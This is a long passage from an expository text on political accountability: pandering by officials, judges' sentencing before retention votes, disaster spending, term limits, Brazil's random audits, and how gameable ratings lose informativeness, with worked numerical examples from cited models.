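An official who is well ahead can make an unpopular choice and still win, and one who is well behind needs a visible success, so both do best by choosing what they think will work. Only an official in a close race gains from making a choice just because it is popular.

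Officials can also defy public opinion to look able. Suppose the challenger has a 55% chance of being able, and voters always learn how the unpopular policy turns out but learn about the popular one only one time in ten. A weak official whose hint agrees with the public has an 88% chance of being right if she follows it, but only about a 9% chance of a success that voters see. The unpopular policy gives her a 12.5% chance of a success that voters see, so she might choose it even though she and the voters both think it is wrong. With these numbers, she would do this only about 5% of the time that she gets a popular hint, because if more weak officials did it, choosing the popular policy would become a sign of ability.

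Voters who can't see a policy's results may rely on news coverage instead. Ashworth and Shotts (2010) added honest but fallible commentators to the model and found that they usually reduce pandering. Snyder explains that there are exceptions. An official who favors the right but unpopular policy may choose the popular one because she fears that commentators will wrongly condemn her. She can sometimes be freer to do what she thinks best if the press criticizes only on overwhelming evidence.

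*Agency Problems in Political Science* (Devdariani, 2022) models voters who must make an effort to learn about a policy's consequences. They generally make more effort after an unpopular choice, which can encourage officials to be truthful. But a strong incumbent may then choose the popular policy to avoid attention, and a weak one may choose the unpopular policy to attract it.

### Politicians and judges

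Maskin and Tirole instead assume that all officials know which policy is right, but that some don't share the public's goals and voters can't tell which officials these are. They compare decisions made by referendum, by an elected politician, and by an official whom voters cannot remove, whom they call a judge.

Suppose the popular policy is right 60% of the time, and 70% of officials share the public's goals, while the rest always prefer the wrong policy. There is one decision in each of two terms, and nobody faces an election after the second. For the office-seeking politician, another term is worth one and a half times as much as getting her own way now. Maskin and Tirole's formulas give these chances of a right decision:

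| Who decides | First term | Second term | Right decisions out of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public, by referendum | 60% | 60% | 1.20 |
| A judge | 70% | 70% | 1.40 |
| An office-seeking politician, no feedback | 60% | 70% | 1.30 |
| A politician who cares more about the policy, no feedback | 70% | 74% | 1.44 |
| An office-seeking politician, results known half the time | 76% | 78% | 1.54 |
| An office-seeking politician, results always known | 100% | 70% | 1.70 |

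Without feedback, the office-seeking politician always chooses the popular policy. The public therefore gets the same first-term policy it would have chosen by referendum, and enters the second term knowing nothing about the official in office. Maskin and Tirole prove that this is always worse than the better of the other two arrangements. Elections help more when officials care strongly about the decision itself, because those who want the wrong thing then reveal this through their choices. Maskin and Tirole therefore expect less pandering on decisions such as whether to go to war, where an official's place in history is at stake.

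The bottom row has the best government in the table, but its election gives voters no information about which officials share their goals. Officials who don't share those goals choose the right policy anyway, because voters will see the result and remove anyone who chose wrongly. The election therefore disciplines officials without selecting among them. All of them win, and 30% do as they please in the second term, when they face no further election. Maskin and Tirole call this "forward-looking pandering", although it isn't pandering in the usual sense because everyone picks the better option.

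Feedback had the opposite effect in the worked example, where it made the vote informative. The effects differ because an official with the wrong goals can choose the right policy whenever doing so benefits her, but an official who doesn't know which policy is right can't deliberately choose it. Seeing results therefore helps voters identify able officials more reliably than it helps them identify honest ones.

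In Maskin and Tirole's model, a politician also has less reason than a judge to pay for research into which policy is right, because she could lose her job by acting on it. Unlike a judge, she will pay for polls if she isn't sure what the public favours. The model treats money spent on polls as pure waste. Maskin and Tirole concede that this may exaggerate the case against politicians, because they assume that learning what people believe doesn't help a politician learn what is good for them. The mayor who discovers from a forecast that the outer districts lack buses is a counterexample to that assumption.

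Maskin and Tirole conclude that judges or appointed officials should make technical decisions, especially where voters know little and results are slow to appear. Judges also do better where the majority's wishes are likely to seriously harm a minority. For decisions that stay with politicians, Maskin and Tirole see value in independent evaluators such as the US General Accounting Office, which make voters more likely to learn how a policy turned out. They suggest that the evaluators should not be elected, because they might pander too.

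### What a precise forecast adds

In both models officials already know which policy is popular, so a forecast of approval matters only when they would otherwise be unsure. That includes many real decisions, since politicians badly misjudge opinion in their own districts. In the worked example, a weak official who could not tell which policy was popular would do best to follow her hint, and her choice would reveal a little about her ability. With an accurate forecast she can match the able officials' 30%, and her choice no longer reveals anything about her ability. The risk of losing this information is greatest on unfamiliar questions, where forecasts are also least accurate for now.

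A campaign can also forecast its own margin of victory. An official who knows she is safe, or that only a visible success can save her, has no reason to pander. Better forecasts should therefore concentrate pandering among officials who know their race is close.

Devdariani studies a related advantage with a model based on one by Canes-Wrone and colleagues. In late 2014 Georgia's currency fell sharply against the dollar, and many Georgians had dollar loans. They turned against the government, although it could have done little to stop the fall. In the model, the official sees such a shock coming, but voters can't separate its effects from those of her policy. If the shock is very large or very small, she doesn't pander. If it is medium-sized and bad, she has reason to pander because doing so might save her job. She also has reason to pander before a medium-sized good shock, in case her own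 information is wrong. The official's foresight prevents some pandering, but voters are worse off overall, partly because they choose worse officials for the next term.

If voters see results before the election, forecasting their reaction to an announcement does little to help a weak official, because her hint is still only 75% accurate, however good her polling model. To predict approval on election day, she has to predict whether the policy will work, as Stockholm's officials would have had to do for the congestion charge. That takes the ability voters are looking for, or advisers and software that can supply it. If weak officials can get good enough advice, they will succeed as often as able ones and voters will no longer be able to tell them apart, but the public will have the right policies as long as the advice is good.

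All this depends on voters seeing the result before they vote and knowing whom to credit for it. The mayor's bridge repair meets neither condition, because its benefits will appear in ten years, under another mayor.

### Presidents before an election

In 2004, Canes-Wrone and Shotts tested the predictions about popularity on American presidents. They compared public opinion with presidential action on 235 budgetary issues between 1972 and 1999. According to Newswise, a research news service, presidents agreed with the public 51% of the time. Agreement was above 90% on health, crime and Social Security, which people encounter in daily life, but 32% on defence spending and foreign aid.

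When the next election was far off, a president's approval rating had no bearing on whether he chose the popular policy. When it was near, the relationship had a hump:

- Below 50% approval, presidents became more likely to choose the popular policy as their approval rose.
- Above 60%, they became less likely to choose it as their approval rose.
- Presidents of average popularity followed opinion most.

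This is the pattern in the table of challengers, and it is hard to explain if presidents simply like to please. But only six re-election campaigns took place in those years, so a few unusual presidents could have produced much of it. Agreement with the public also does not prove pandering unless we know that the president believed another policy was better.

### Judges before a retention vote

Sentencing is closer to a clean test, because the right sentence for a robbery does not depend on when the judge next faces the voters. In *Accountability and Coercion*, Huber and Gordon (2004) examined 22,095 sentences for aggravated assault, rape and robbery in Pennsylvania in the 1990s. Trial judges there face a yes-or-no vote every ten years, with no opponent. Because judges don't all face this vote in the same year, Huber and Gordon could separate the effect of a coming election from that of the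 calendar year. In another version of the analysis, they compared each judge's sentences only with others by the same judge.

Judges about to face voters gave sentences about three months longer than judges who had just won a term, and the median sentence was only 12 months. Huber and Gordon attribute at least 1,818 to 2,705 years of additional prison time to the elections in the cases they studied.

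Huber and Gordon explain the direction of the change by what voters hear about. Few people follow a judge's work, but a convict who commits another crime after a short sentence makes the news. An excessive sentence rarely does, since nearly every convict claims to have had one. They cite an experiment in which almost everyone who read a newspaper report of a case wanted a harsher sentence, while far fewer of those who read a detailed account of the court proceedings did. The judges seem to have responded to the opinion voters would form from the news rather than the one they would have formed at the trial.

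Cohen, Klement and Neeman (2015), in *Judicial Decision Making*, also used Pennsylvania data but found that lenient judges became harsher before elections and strict ones became milder. Huber and Gordon had looked for this pattern and rejected it, because even the judges they rated as most punitive gave longer sentences as the vote approached. Huber and Gordon inferred strictness from a judge's age, sex and experience as a prosecutor, while Cohen and colleagues used the judge's reputation from past sentences. Past sentences are the more direct measure, but a judge who has had an unusually harsh run will tend to look milder afterwards by chance, even without an election.

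Which paper is right matters a great deal to defendants. Cohen and colleagues' finding would be the more troubling of the two for voters, because it means judges become harder to tell apart just before voters assess them.

Nearly all such judges keep their seats, which could mean either independence or obedience, as with Friedrich's Foreign Office. But their sentencing changes as the election approaches, which is evidence of obedience.

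### Disasters that didn't happen

Voters can judge only the results they can see, and they don't see the flood that a levee prevented. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared federal disaster spending with presidential votes in American counties over the five elections from 1988 to 2004. Raising a county's relief spending from $1 to $10 per person gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points there. They detected no gain from spending on preparedness.

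Yet Healy and Malhotra estimate that a dollar spent on preparedness prevents about $15 of future damage, more than $7 of it within a single election cycle. The government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness over the period. The $15 is an average, and they accept that further projects would probably save less, since governments tend to do the most urgent ones first.

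Simple forgetfulness doesn't explain why voters failed to reward preparedness projects. This was true even when one president started and finished a project, and money spent in the year before an election won no more votes than money spent earlier. Voters did respond to who received the money, since relief paid directly to individuals won votes but relief spent on shared needs such as clearing debris did not.

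Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, reject the conclusion that voters care only about relief. In large national surveys, most respondents wanted more spending on prevention even at the cost of higher taxes or less relief, and they favoured candidates who offered it. Survey answers can overstate support for sensible policies, but many respondents brought up prevention before the interviewers did, and ballot measures on prevention passed as often as other measures. Gilens and colleagues suggest that voters don't reward prevention because they seldom hear about it. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarizes research by Sarah Anderson, Rob DeLeo and Kristin Taylor, who found that legislators underestimate how much their constituents value preparedness.

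Both sets of findings can be right, because Healy and Malhotra measured what officials gained and Gilens and colleagues measured what people wanted. A forecast of approval could predict either one, and the choice could change what a mayor does. A model trained on past election results would predict no reward for a levee, so a mayor who followed it would not build one. A model trained on survey answers would predict strong support, which might lead her to build the levee and publicize it.

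### Polls as a guide to wording

Lawrence Jacobs and Robert Shapiro dispute the premise that politicians follow polls when they choose policy. In *Politicians Don't Pander* (2000), they studied Bill Clinton's attempt to reform health care in 1993 and 1994 and the Republican Congress that followed under Newt Gingrich. They concluded that leaders on both sides chose policies for their own reasons, such as ideology and the demands of party activists, then used polls and focus groups to find wording that would win public support, a practice they called "crafted talk". They accepted that politicians attend more closely to public opinion as elections approach.

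Much of the other evidence fits this. Presidents agreed with the public on 51% of budget issues, less than we would expect if they obeyed polls, and Matsusaka found that legislators mostly vote with their own ideology. But Jacobs and Shapiro relied heavily on two episodes in which party leaders had unusually ambitious plans. An ordinary official with no plan of her own is freer to follow public opinion, and the judges in Pennsylvania changed their decisions, not only their explanations.

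If Jacobs and Shapiro are right, we can still infer what an official believes from her policies, but her approval rating is less reliable because it depends partly on how well her staff tested the wording. Clinton's health care plan failed in 1994 despite extensive polling, so testing the wording didn't guarantee public support. Language models now make this kind of testing much cheaper.

### Candidates who exaggerate

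Some models predict the opposite of pandering. Navin Kartik, Francesco Squintani and Katrin Tinn consider two candidates who each have private information and care only about winning. Voters see both platforms and infer what each candidate has learned.

Suppose voters think that repairing a bridge properly would cost $10 million. Two candidates each consult their own engineer, and one engineer estimates $16 million and the other $10 million. Each estimate deserves as much weight as the voters' original view. If each candidate honestly averages her engineer's estimate with the voters' view, one proposes $13 million and the other $10 million. Voters can infer both estimates from these proposals, so they average all three figures and get $12 million. The $13 million proposal is closer to that average, so the candidate who departed further from the voters' original view wins.

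This gives candidates a reason to overstate what they have learned, which Kartik and colleagues call anti-pandering. In the example, they would give their engineers' figures two thirds of the weight instead of half and propose $14 million and $10 million. The voters' preferred figure of $12 million is then halfway between the two, so each candidate wins half the time, whatever her engineer found. Voters can still work out the engineers' estimates from the platforms by allowing for the exaggeration, but the election result carries no information about those estimates. The model also has an equilibrium in which both candidates ignore their engineers and propose $10 million.

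Whether candidates exaggerate or pander depends on how much voters infer from a platform. In *Polarization and Pandering in Common Interest Elections*, some voters think the best policy lies between the two platforms, so a candidate can win them over by moving towards her opponent. Candidates who care enough about winning adopt identical centrist platforms, even when everyone knows those policies are undesirable.

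*Overreacting and Posturing* describes an equilibrium in which voters re-elect an incumbent only if her policy is bold enough. Informed incumbents overreact to modest problems, and uninformed ones sometimes take bold action to look informed. If voters reward boldness in this way, a good forecast will predict higher approval for bold policies, whether or not the incumbent is informed.

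## When better conduct makes records less revealing

Voters often judge officials by results, such as whether the streets are clean, the buses run and the accounts balance, without knowing which policies produced them. Most results depend on effort as well as ability, and the fear of losing office makes officials of every type work harder. If they all perform well, voters may learn little about any one of them from a good record, even though results look harder to fake than popular choices.

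### Elections as punishment

In the first economic models of accountability, all politicians are alike, so voters have no types to learn about and can use their votes only to reward or punish. Barro (1973), in *The Control of Politicians*, described an officeholder who gains personally from public spending and so pushes it above the level the public wants, and asked how far elections could restrain her. Ferejohn (1986), in *Incumbent performance and electoral control*, modeled voters who judge what the incumbent has done, whereas earlier theories had them compare candidates' promises.

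Suppose the mayor values another term at 10 and avoiding the work of keeping the streets clean at 3. The streets look clean 90% of the time if she does the work and 50% of the time if she doesn't. If voters re-elect her only when the streets look clean, working raises her chance of winning by 40 percentage points. That is worth 4 to her, which is more than 3, so she works. One mayor in ten still loses because of a snowstorm or a strike, even though voters know she worked as hard as the winners did. Voters learn nothing about her from the result, but she keeps the streets clean because they will remove her if the streets look dirty.

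Even a pattern in such results can mislead. In *Incumbent performance and electoral control*, Ferejohn concluded that voters should hold officials to the same standard in every term. In a comment on that paper, Gieczewski and Li (2023) found a flaw in his analysis and showed that voters get more effort early on if they relax the standard over time. An observer who saw long-serving officials win with weaker records might conclude that voters had learned to trust them, but all politicians in this model are the same, so voters have nothing to learn about them.

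Fearon raised a deeper problem in 1999. Voters in the example can carry out their threat because a newcomer would do exactly as well as the mayor they remove. If they instead expected the mayor to do even slightly better than a newcomer, they would gain by keeping her, whatever the streets looked like on election day. She can foresee this, so she has no reason to work. Ashworth and colleagues put Fearon's point more generally, saying that a voting rule chosen only for its incentives is generally not credible once candidates differ.

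Voters who care about an official's type may remove officials after bad results, because bad results suggest a poor type. Officials who fear looking like a poor type will work to avoid bad results. But this discipline works only if results reveal type. If fear makes good and poor types perform equally well, dirty streets reflect only bad luck, and voters who look only to the future have no reason to punish anyone for them.

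### Can voters punish without learning?

Voters can keep politicians working even when records don't reveal what kind of politician each one is, if everyone has the right expectations. Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei (2025), in *Replacement and Reputation*, model a long line of voters who each see an official's past performance and either keep her or draw a replacement from a pool. Some politicians always work. The rest are opportunists, who like office but dislike effort. If effort is only a small burden, performance is a good guide to effort and politicians care enough about the future, there is an equilibrium in which everyone always works. Voters then learn nothing about an official's type, because both types behave identically. They can still punish a bad result, since any replacement will work just as hard. Even if replacing an official is slightly burdensome, voters will do it after a bad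 result if they expect that an opportunist they kept would stop working.

The same conditions allow a much worse fixed point, with endless turnover and repeated shirking. Voters there sometimes remove an official whose record suggests she is better than average, because they correctly expect her to shirk if she is an opportunist. The institutions do not determine which of the two fixed points a society reaches.

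When the conditions fail, voters can't keep opportunists working all the time. Kartik and colleagues prove that this guarantees a good outcome in the long run, because eventually opportunists reveal themselves and lose office, and voters find a politician of the good type and keep her forever.

A change in the burden of good performance can move a city from one case to the other. Suppose results correctly show whether an official worked in 60% of cases, and she values the next term at 80% of the present one. If the burden of effort equals 30% of what office is worth to her, then under the formula in *Replacement and Reputation*, constant effort is possible only if she values the next term at 94% or more. Her 80% is too low, so voters will eventually settle on a good official. If better forecasts of what residents need reduce the burden to 10%, the required figure falls to 42%. Constant effort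 immediately becomes possible, but voters are no longer guaranteed to find a good official eventually.

That guarantee may offer little comfort, because "eventually" could mean after many terms of poor government. It also depends on there being a type of decision-maker who works hard with no incentive, and on types never changing.

### Effort and ability

Officials in *Replacement and Reputation* know what type they are. Ashworth and colleagues show that discipline can hide ability even when officials don't know their own, so that none of them is bluffing. In their model, what the public gets depends on the official's effort and her type, plus luck:

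output = f(effort, type) + noise

Voters see only the output. They know how much effort to expect, so they can work out what a good and a poor official would each produce on average. The closer these two averages are, the more easily luck hides the difference, and the weaker the output is as evidence of the official's type.

More effort can narrow or widen the gap between the average results of good and poor officials. Effort and type are substitutes if extra effort helps poor officials more, and complements if it helps good ones more. The table gives an example of each, assuming that luck has a standard deviation of 1 and that 60% of politicians in the pool are good.

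| Case | Average output of poor / good officials | Share of poor / good officials who win | Good officials next term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes, moderate effort | 35 / 37 | 16% / 84% | 76% |
| Substitutes, high effort | 38 / 39 | 31% / 69% | 69% |
| Complements, low effort | 1 / 2 | 31% / 69% | 69% |
| Complements, high effort | 2 / 4 | 16% / 84% | 76% |

In the first two rows, which come from an example by Ashworth and colleagues, officials move from moderate to high effort when the value of office doubles. Average output in the first term rises from 36.2 to 38.6. But the gap between good and poor officials halves, so voters make more mistakes, and expected output in the second term falls from 27.5 to 24.9. Voters end up slightly worse off, with a two-term total of 63.5 instead of 63.7. This result depends on the extreme assumption that in the last term, when nobody has a reason to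 work, a good official still produces 36 and a poor one produces nothing. If the choice of official mattered less, voters would gain from the extra effort.

In the last two rows, output is effort multiplied by ability, so doubling effort also doubles the gap in output between more and less able officials. Voters therefore get better evidence of ability as well as more output.

The same job can involve both cases. An official's work on an ambitious reform achieves more when she has a good relationship with the civil service, because her staff work harder on it. But if her work is checking that staff do their jobs, extra checking achieves more when the relationship is poor, because they would otherwise do less.

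A tool that ranks options by predicted approval mostly resembles a substitute for competence. It gives an official who doesn't understand her city the same answers a knowledgeable official would have reached without it, at least where the public's first reaction is a good guide. A forecast that identifies a problem without solving it, as with the buses in the outer districts, is closer to a complement, because a competent mayor gains more from it than an incompetent one.

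Ashworth and colleagues also answer part of Fearon's objection. Even voters who only want to select good types may be able to choose among several credible standards. With slightly different costs of effort, the example in the first two rows has two fixed points. If voters expect moderate effort, they re-elect officials who produce more than 36, and officials respond with moderate effort. If they expect high effort, they require 38.5, and officials respond with high effort. Voters can therefore influence discipline through their expectations, without making a threat they would later regret carrying out.

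Judging discipline by how strict voters are is also risky. Suppose an incumbent has only a 10% chance of being good and her challenger has an 80% chance. When effort and ability are complements, as in the last two rows, voters require an output of 5.1 if they expect low effort and 4.8 if they expect high effort. The standard falls because high effort makes a strong result more convincing evidence that the incumbent is good, so a lower output is enough to overcome voters' doubts.

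### Raising the value of office

An official who knows she is a poor type can deliberately copy a good one. Duggan and Martinelli (2019), in *Electoral Accountability and Responsive Democracy*, study what happens as holding office becomes more valuable. In their example, if officials ignored re-election, poor ones would produce 1 and good ones 2, plus or minus some luck. When office has almost no extra value, officials do roughly this, and voters re-elect anyone who produces more than 1.5. About 31% of poor officials and 69% of good ones win re-election.

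When office is much more valuable, voters require a performance of 4.2. Good officials aim for about 5. Poor officials give up 21% of the time and produce their usual 1, but otherwise aim for 4.5. Overall, about 49% of poor officials and 78% of good ones win. As the value of office grows without limit, poor officials almost never give up, the two types perform almost identically, and nearly everyone wins.

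Whether the public benefits depends on what officials are producing. More effort on schools or roads is welcome, but Duggan and Martinelli also consider policies that can go too far, such as economic stimulus. In that case, every official overstimulates the economy before the election to show that she is good at managing it. Voters know this is harmful, but an official who held back would look bad at managing the economy.

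### Paying to look good

Many records build up over years, and the person reading them can end the relationship at any time. *Learning from Manipulable Signals* (Ekmekci, Gorno and colleagues, 2021) models an investor who backs a startup without knowing how good it is. The investor sees a stream of performance reports, such as user numbers, and from time to time has a chance to withdraw. The reports tend to improve if the startup is good, but not if it is poor, unless its founders pay to improve them, perhaps with promotions that attract unprofitable customers.

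Impatient founders never pay, because they would rather keep the money. Patient founders pay only when it might make a difference, since they are safe without paying if their reputation is good and have little hope if it is very bad. In one worked case, they start paying when the investor thinks there is a 20% chance that the startup is poor. They pay most at 57%, where the investor would withdraw, and stop at 63%.

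The founders never imitate a good startup all the time, because the investor would then ignore the reports and the imitation would gain them nothing. But the reports are least informative when the investor's decision could go either way, which is when the investor needs them most.

Expected performance can therefore rise just before the investor withdraws. Ekmekci and colleagues mention Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain that reported a 470% increase in items sold in the third quarter of 2019. Its share price fell 75% the following April, when it admitted to fabricating sales. The case fits the prediction but doesn't test it, because nobody has counted the firms that reported a sudden improvement and really were doing well, and because fabricating figures is different from paying to produce real ones.

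One would expect more precise reports to help the investor, since luck then hides less. But they also make imitation more worthwhile, because each improvement counts for more. Which effect wins depends on how often the investor can withdraw. As reports become extremely precise, they stop being useful if chances to withdraw arrive faster than this rate:

founders' discount rate × cost of imitation ÷ what they still earn while imitating

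Suppose a poor official discounts the future by 10% a year. If imitating a good official would use up half the benefit of office, she would lose as much as she kept, and the threshold would be 0.1 a year, or one chance to remove her every ten years. Elections every four years are more frequent than that, so she would imitate almost constantly, and very precise monitoring would be no better for voters than none. If imitation used up four fifths of the benefit, the threshold would be one chance every two and a half years. Four-year elections would then be infrequent enough for precise monitoring to expose her quickly. These figures are rough because the model has chances to withdraw come at random, unlike elections. But they show why it matters if a predictive tool makes imitation easier.

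"No useful information" here means that the observer may still learn something, but never enough to make her better off than if she had decided on her first impression. This also happens, at any level of precision, when both sides are very patient. A patient observer is willing to wait for more evidence, but a patient poor type is even more willing to make sacrifices for a good reputation that will last. When only the observer is very patient, she learns something useful.

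These results depend on several assumptions:

- The poor type knows that it is poor and always wants the relationship to continue.
- It can secretly pay to produce the same record as a good type.
- The observer wants to end the relationship only with a poor type, and can't commit herself to ignoring future evidence.
- The record matters to the observer only as evidence.

The last assumption suits an investor waiting to learn whether a business is viable, but it suits voters less well. A mayor who imitates a competent one by fixing the roads gives the city good roads, as discipline is meant to do. If she improves only the figures in her annual report, the imitation uses the city's resources without benefiting it. Ekmekci and colleagues suggest deadlines, grace periods and large fines as remedies. A grace period works by committing voters to ignore an official's first year, which gives her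 less reason to polish that year's figures.

### What the public should see

The effect of transparency on accountability depends on which part of an official's work the public sees. *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (2005), by the economist Andrea Prat, distinguishes information about what an expert did from information about what happened as a result. When an employer can see what an expert did, an expert who wants to look able has reason to pander by doing what people expect of an able expert. Her decisions get worse and reveal less about her ability. When the employer can see the consequences, she gains by being right, so her decisions improve and reveal more about her ability.

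In the earlier example, voters could see which policy an official chose, and a weak official who received an unpopular hint followed it only if voters learned the result at least eight times in nine. Suppose instead that voters can't see her choice but sometimes learn whether it succeeded. Her choice can then affect their vote only when they learn the result, so she does best to choose the policy more likely to succeed, which is the one her hint supports. She therefore follows the hint even if voters learn the result only one time in ten.

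Secrecy is more practical for committee meetings and confidential briefings than for public decisions, because voters can rarely avoid seeing which policy a mayor has adopted. It also protects officials who are lazy or dishonest. Prat's problem arises only when the official knows something about the right action that the public doesn't. The public already knows that a mayor shouldn't steal, so publishing what she did with public money doesn't tempt her to ignore good advice.

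### Governors who can't run again

Term limits offer a way to measure discipline and selection separately. Alt, Bueno de Mesquita and Rose (2011), in *Disentangling Accountability and Competence in Elections*, studied American governors between 1950 and 2000. In that period, 14 states that had allowed governors only one term in a row began to allow two. This produced three groups to compare:

- First-term governors who could not run again had survived no re-election and had no election to fear.
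- First-term governors who could run again had also survived none, but they had a reason to work.
- Second-term governors who could not run again had no election to fear, but voters had already chosen to keep them.

Comparing the first two groups isolates the effect of discipline, while comparing the first and third shows the combined effect of selection and experience. The table gives each group's difference from the first, adjusted for state, year and other influences.

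| Measure | First term, could run again | Second term, could not run again |
|---|---|---|
| State spending per person | 5% lower | 4% lower |
| State taxes per person | 4% lower | 3% lower |
| Interest rate on state debt | 0.06 points lower | 0.07 points lower |
| Annual economic growth | 0.7 points higher | 0.5 points higher (not statistically significant) |

Both effects are visible and about the same size. The second-term governors had won re-election on records they built while they had a strong incentive to work, and they still did better than the first group after that incentive was gone. Either those records had revealed something about ability despite the pressure to perform, or a first term had taught the governors enough to account for the difference. Alt and colleagues can't separate these explanations. They also count low taxes and spending as good performance, which not every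 voter would accept.

These findings explain an older puzzle. Timothy Besley and Anne Case had found that governors under term limits taxed and spent more than others, but that the difference faded over the decades. Alt and colleagues point out that the earlier term-limited governors were mostly in their only term, while the later ones had usually won re-election first, so selection and experience increasingly made up for the lack of discipline from facing another election.

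The study doesn't show whether stronger discipline makes selection harder. In its model, effort helps competent governors succeed, but incompetent ones fail however hard they try. Effort and ability are therefore complements by assumption, so the trade-off that Ashworth and colleagues describe can't arise. Findings from other studies differ on whether discipline or selection has the larger effect. Alt and colleagues cite research on Italian mayors by Stefano Gagliarducci and Tommaso Nannicini, who attributed most of the improvement from higher pay to better people taking office. Duggan and Martinelli cite work by Aruoba and co-authors that found strong discipline but only weak selection in some circumstances.

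### Random audits in Brazil

Corruption is harder for voters to judge, because officials try to hide it. In 2003 Brazil's federal government began auditing how randomly chosen municipalities had spent federal money and releasing the findings to the public and the media. *Electoral Accountability and Corruption* (Ferraz and Finan, 2011) used the audit reports to compare mayors who could run again with mayors who could not. Those who could run again misappropriated 27% less.

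Brazilian mayors may serve only two consecutive terms, so the mayors who could not run again had already won re-election. If voters had been good at removing corrupt mayors, this group should have been more honest than average. Its members stole more, which suggests that discipline was strong and that voters had not selected for honesty very well. Long-serving mayors may also have had more practice at stealing, which would make discipline look stronger than it was. Ferraz and Finan found larger differences where people had less access to information and the courts were less likely to punish corruption. This may be because a good local press and active courts already restrain every mayor, so elections add less restraint.

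The lottery also made it possible to test what happens when voters learn more, because chance decided which municipalities had their audits published before the 2004 elections and which only afterwards. In an early version of *Exposing Corrupt Politicians*, Ferraz and Finan (2006) estimated that the audits reduced an incumbent's likelihood of re-election by about 20%, with a larger effect in places that had a local radio station. In the published version, they compare municipalities where auditors had reported the same amount of corruption. An average over all mayors would mix two effects, since an audit can help an honest mayor as well as hurt a corrupt one.

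Because chance determined the timing, this is strong evidence that voters used the information when they had it. A forecast based on past votes and polls would have been of little use to a corrupt mayor, because it would have reflected what voters thought of her before they knew what she had done.

The audits could help voters tell mayors apart partly because few mayors could count on being audited. A surprise audit records how a mayor behaved when she thought nobody would check. If every town expected a published audit before every election, many corrupt mayors would presumably stop stealing. The towns would keep more of their money, but a clean report would no longer show whether a mayor was honest or just afraid of being caught.

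## Ratings when some can game them better than others

Unlike a mayor, who can't prepare for a surprise audit, a seller can work on her star rating every day. She can remind happy customers to post reviews, offer refunds to unhappy ones or pay for praise. Buyers know this happens, and they could allow for it if every seller did it equally well. They misjudge sellers because some are much better at it than others.

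### How gaming scrambles a ranking

Frankel and Kartik (2021), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, model the score that buyers see as:

x = η + mβγ

Here η is the seller's true quality, such as the average rating she would get from genuine customers. Her gaming ability, γ, is how far she can raise her score without improving her quality, which depends on her skill, money and scruples. How easily anyone can manipulate this kind of score is m, and how strongly buyers respond to it is β. Sellers game more when β is higher, because each extra point earns them more.

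Suppose m is 1, β is 0.68 and every seller has a gaming ability of 1. Every score is then 0.68 too high. Buyers who know this can subtract 0.68 to get each seller's true quality, and buyers who don't will still rank the sellers correctly.

Suppose sellers differ in how well they can game their ratings. One seller has a quality of 1 and a gaming ability of 0, both measured from the average, so her score is 1. Her rival has a quality of 0 and a gaming ability of 1.6, so he ranks above her with a score of 1.09. Buyers can't correct for this, because a score of 1.09 could belong to a good seller who games very little or a mediocre one who games a lot.

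How far should buyers trust such scores? Suppose quality and gaming ability are unrelated and each has a variance of 1. If buyers took scores at face value, with β at 1, their average squared error in judging quality would be 1, the same as if they ignored the scores completely. Buyers who then checked the scores against sellers' true quality would find that only half of the variation in scores reflected quality, and would cut β to 0.5. Sellers would game less in response, the scores would improve, and buyers would start to trust them more again. These adjustments settle at a fixed point where:

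β + m²β³ = 1

At the fixed point, β also equals the share of the variation in scores that reflects quality. That share is 0.68 when m is 1, 0.40 when m is 3 and 0.20 when m is 10.

A higher m can mean that gaming has become easier or that sellers have more to gain from a good score, since both have the same effect in the model. The model therefore implies that a score becomes worse evidence as more depends on it. A mayor has more reason to make her record look better when losing an election could end her career than when losing would matter little to her.

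How much a score tells buyers also depends on whether the best gamers tend to have higher or lower quality. Frankel and Kartik suggest that sellers who pay for fake reviews may also cut corners on their products, while students with the best exam coaching often had better schooling too. With m at 1, buyers can predict 68% of the variation in quality from the score when gaming ability and quality are uncorrelated. This rises to 85% when the correlation is 0.5 and falls to 47% when it is −0.5. Similarly, in the first worked example, a forecasting tool did harm when it helped poor officials more than good ones.

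A new tool can change both how easy gaming is and how much people differ in their ability to do it. Suppose a program predicts which product descriptions and replies to complaints will win high ratings, and this makes gaming three times as easy. If sellers differ in gaming ability as much as before, the share falls from 0.68 to 0.40. But if the program is so simple that it also cuts the spread in ability to a quarter of what it was, the share rises to 0.76. Everyone then games more, but the scores are a better guide to quality. Politicians' forecasts of approval could have either effect, depending on whether every campaign can afford equally good ones.

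Advice on raising a score can also lead to real improvement, which Frankel and Kartik leave out. *How Strategic Agents Respond* (2025) models people who face a published decision rule and ask a language model how to divide their effort. It separates features that make a person better qualified from features that only raise the score. If the advice favours the first kind, a higher score can reflect higher quality.

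### Trusting a score less than it deserves

Frankel and Kartik propose that the buyer respond to the score less than the evidence seems to justify. With m at 1, a buyer who commits to a β of 0.59 instead of 0.68 gives sellers less reason to game. Quality then accounts for 0.74 of the variation in scores, and the buyer's average squared error falls from 0.32 to 0.29. In the earlier example, the rival's score falls to 0.94 and the better seller ranks first again.

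| Ease of gaming (m) | β and quality share at the fixed point | Error at the fixed point | Best β with commitment | Quality share with commitment | Error with commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.77 |

The remedy works because β at the fixed point is already the best response to the current scores. Moving β slightly away from that value adds almost nothing to the buyer's error, while even a small cut in gaming reduces the error noticeably. The gains in the table are modest, with commitment cutting the error by about 9% when m is 1 and about 4% when m is 10. But the gains can be very large if the worst sellers are nearly always the best gamers. Frankel and Kartik show that in one extreme case of this kind, the score is almost useless at the fixed point and commitment makes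 it almost perfectly accurate.

The buyer also has to stick to the response of 0.59 she committed to. Once sellers have cut back their gaming, her best response to the scores is 0.74. If sellers expect her to switch to it, they will go back to gaming.

Competing buyers find this harder still, because one small buyer has no effect on how much sellers game. With m at 1, her average squared error depends on what she and the other buyers do:

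| | She uses the scores fully | She holds back to 0.59 |
|---|---|---|
| Others use the scores fully | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| Others hold back to 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.29 |

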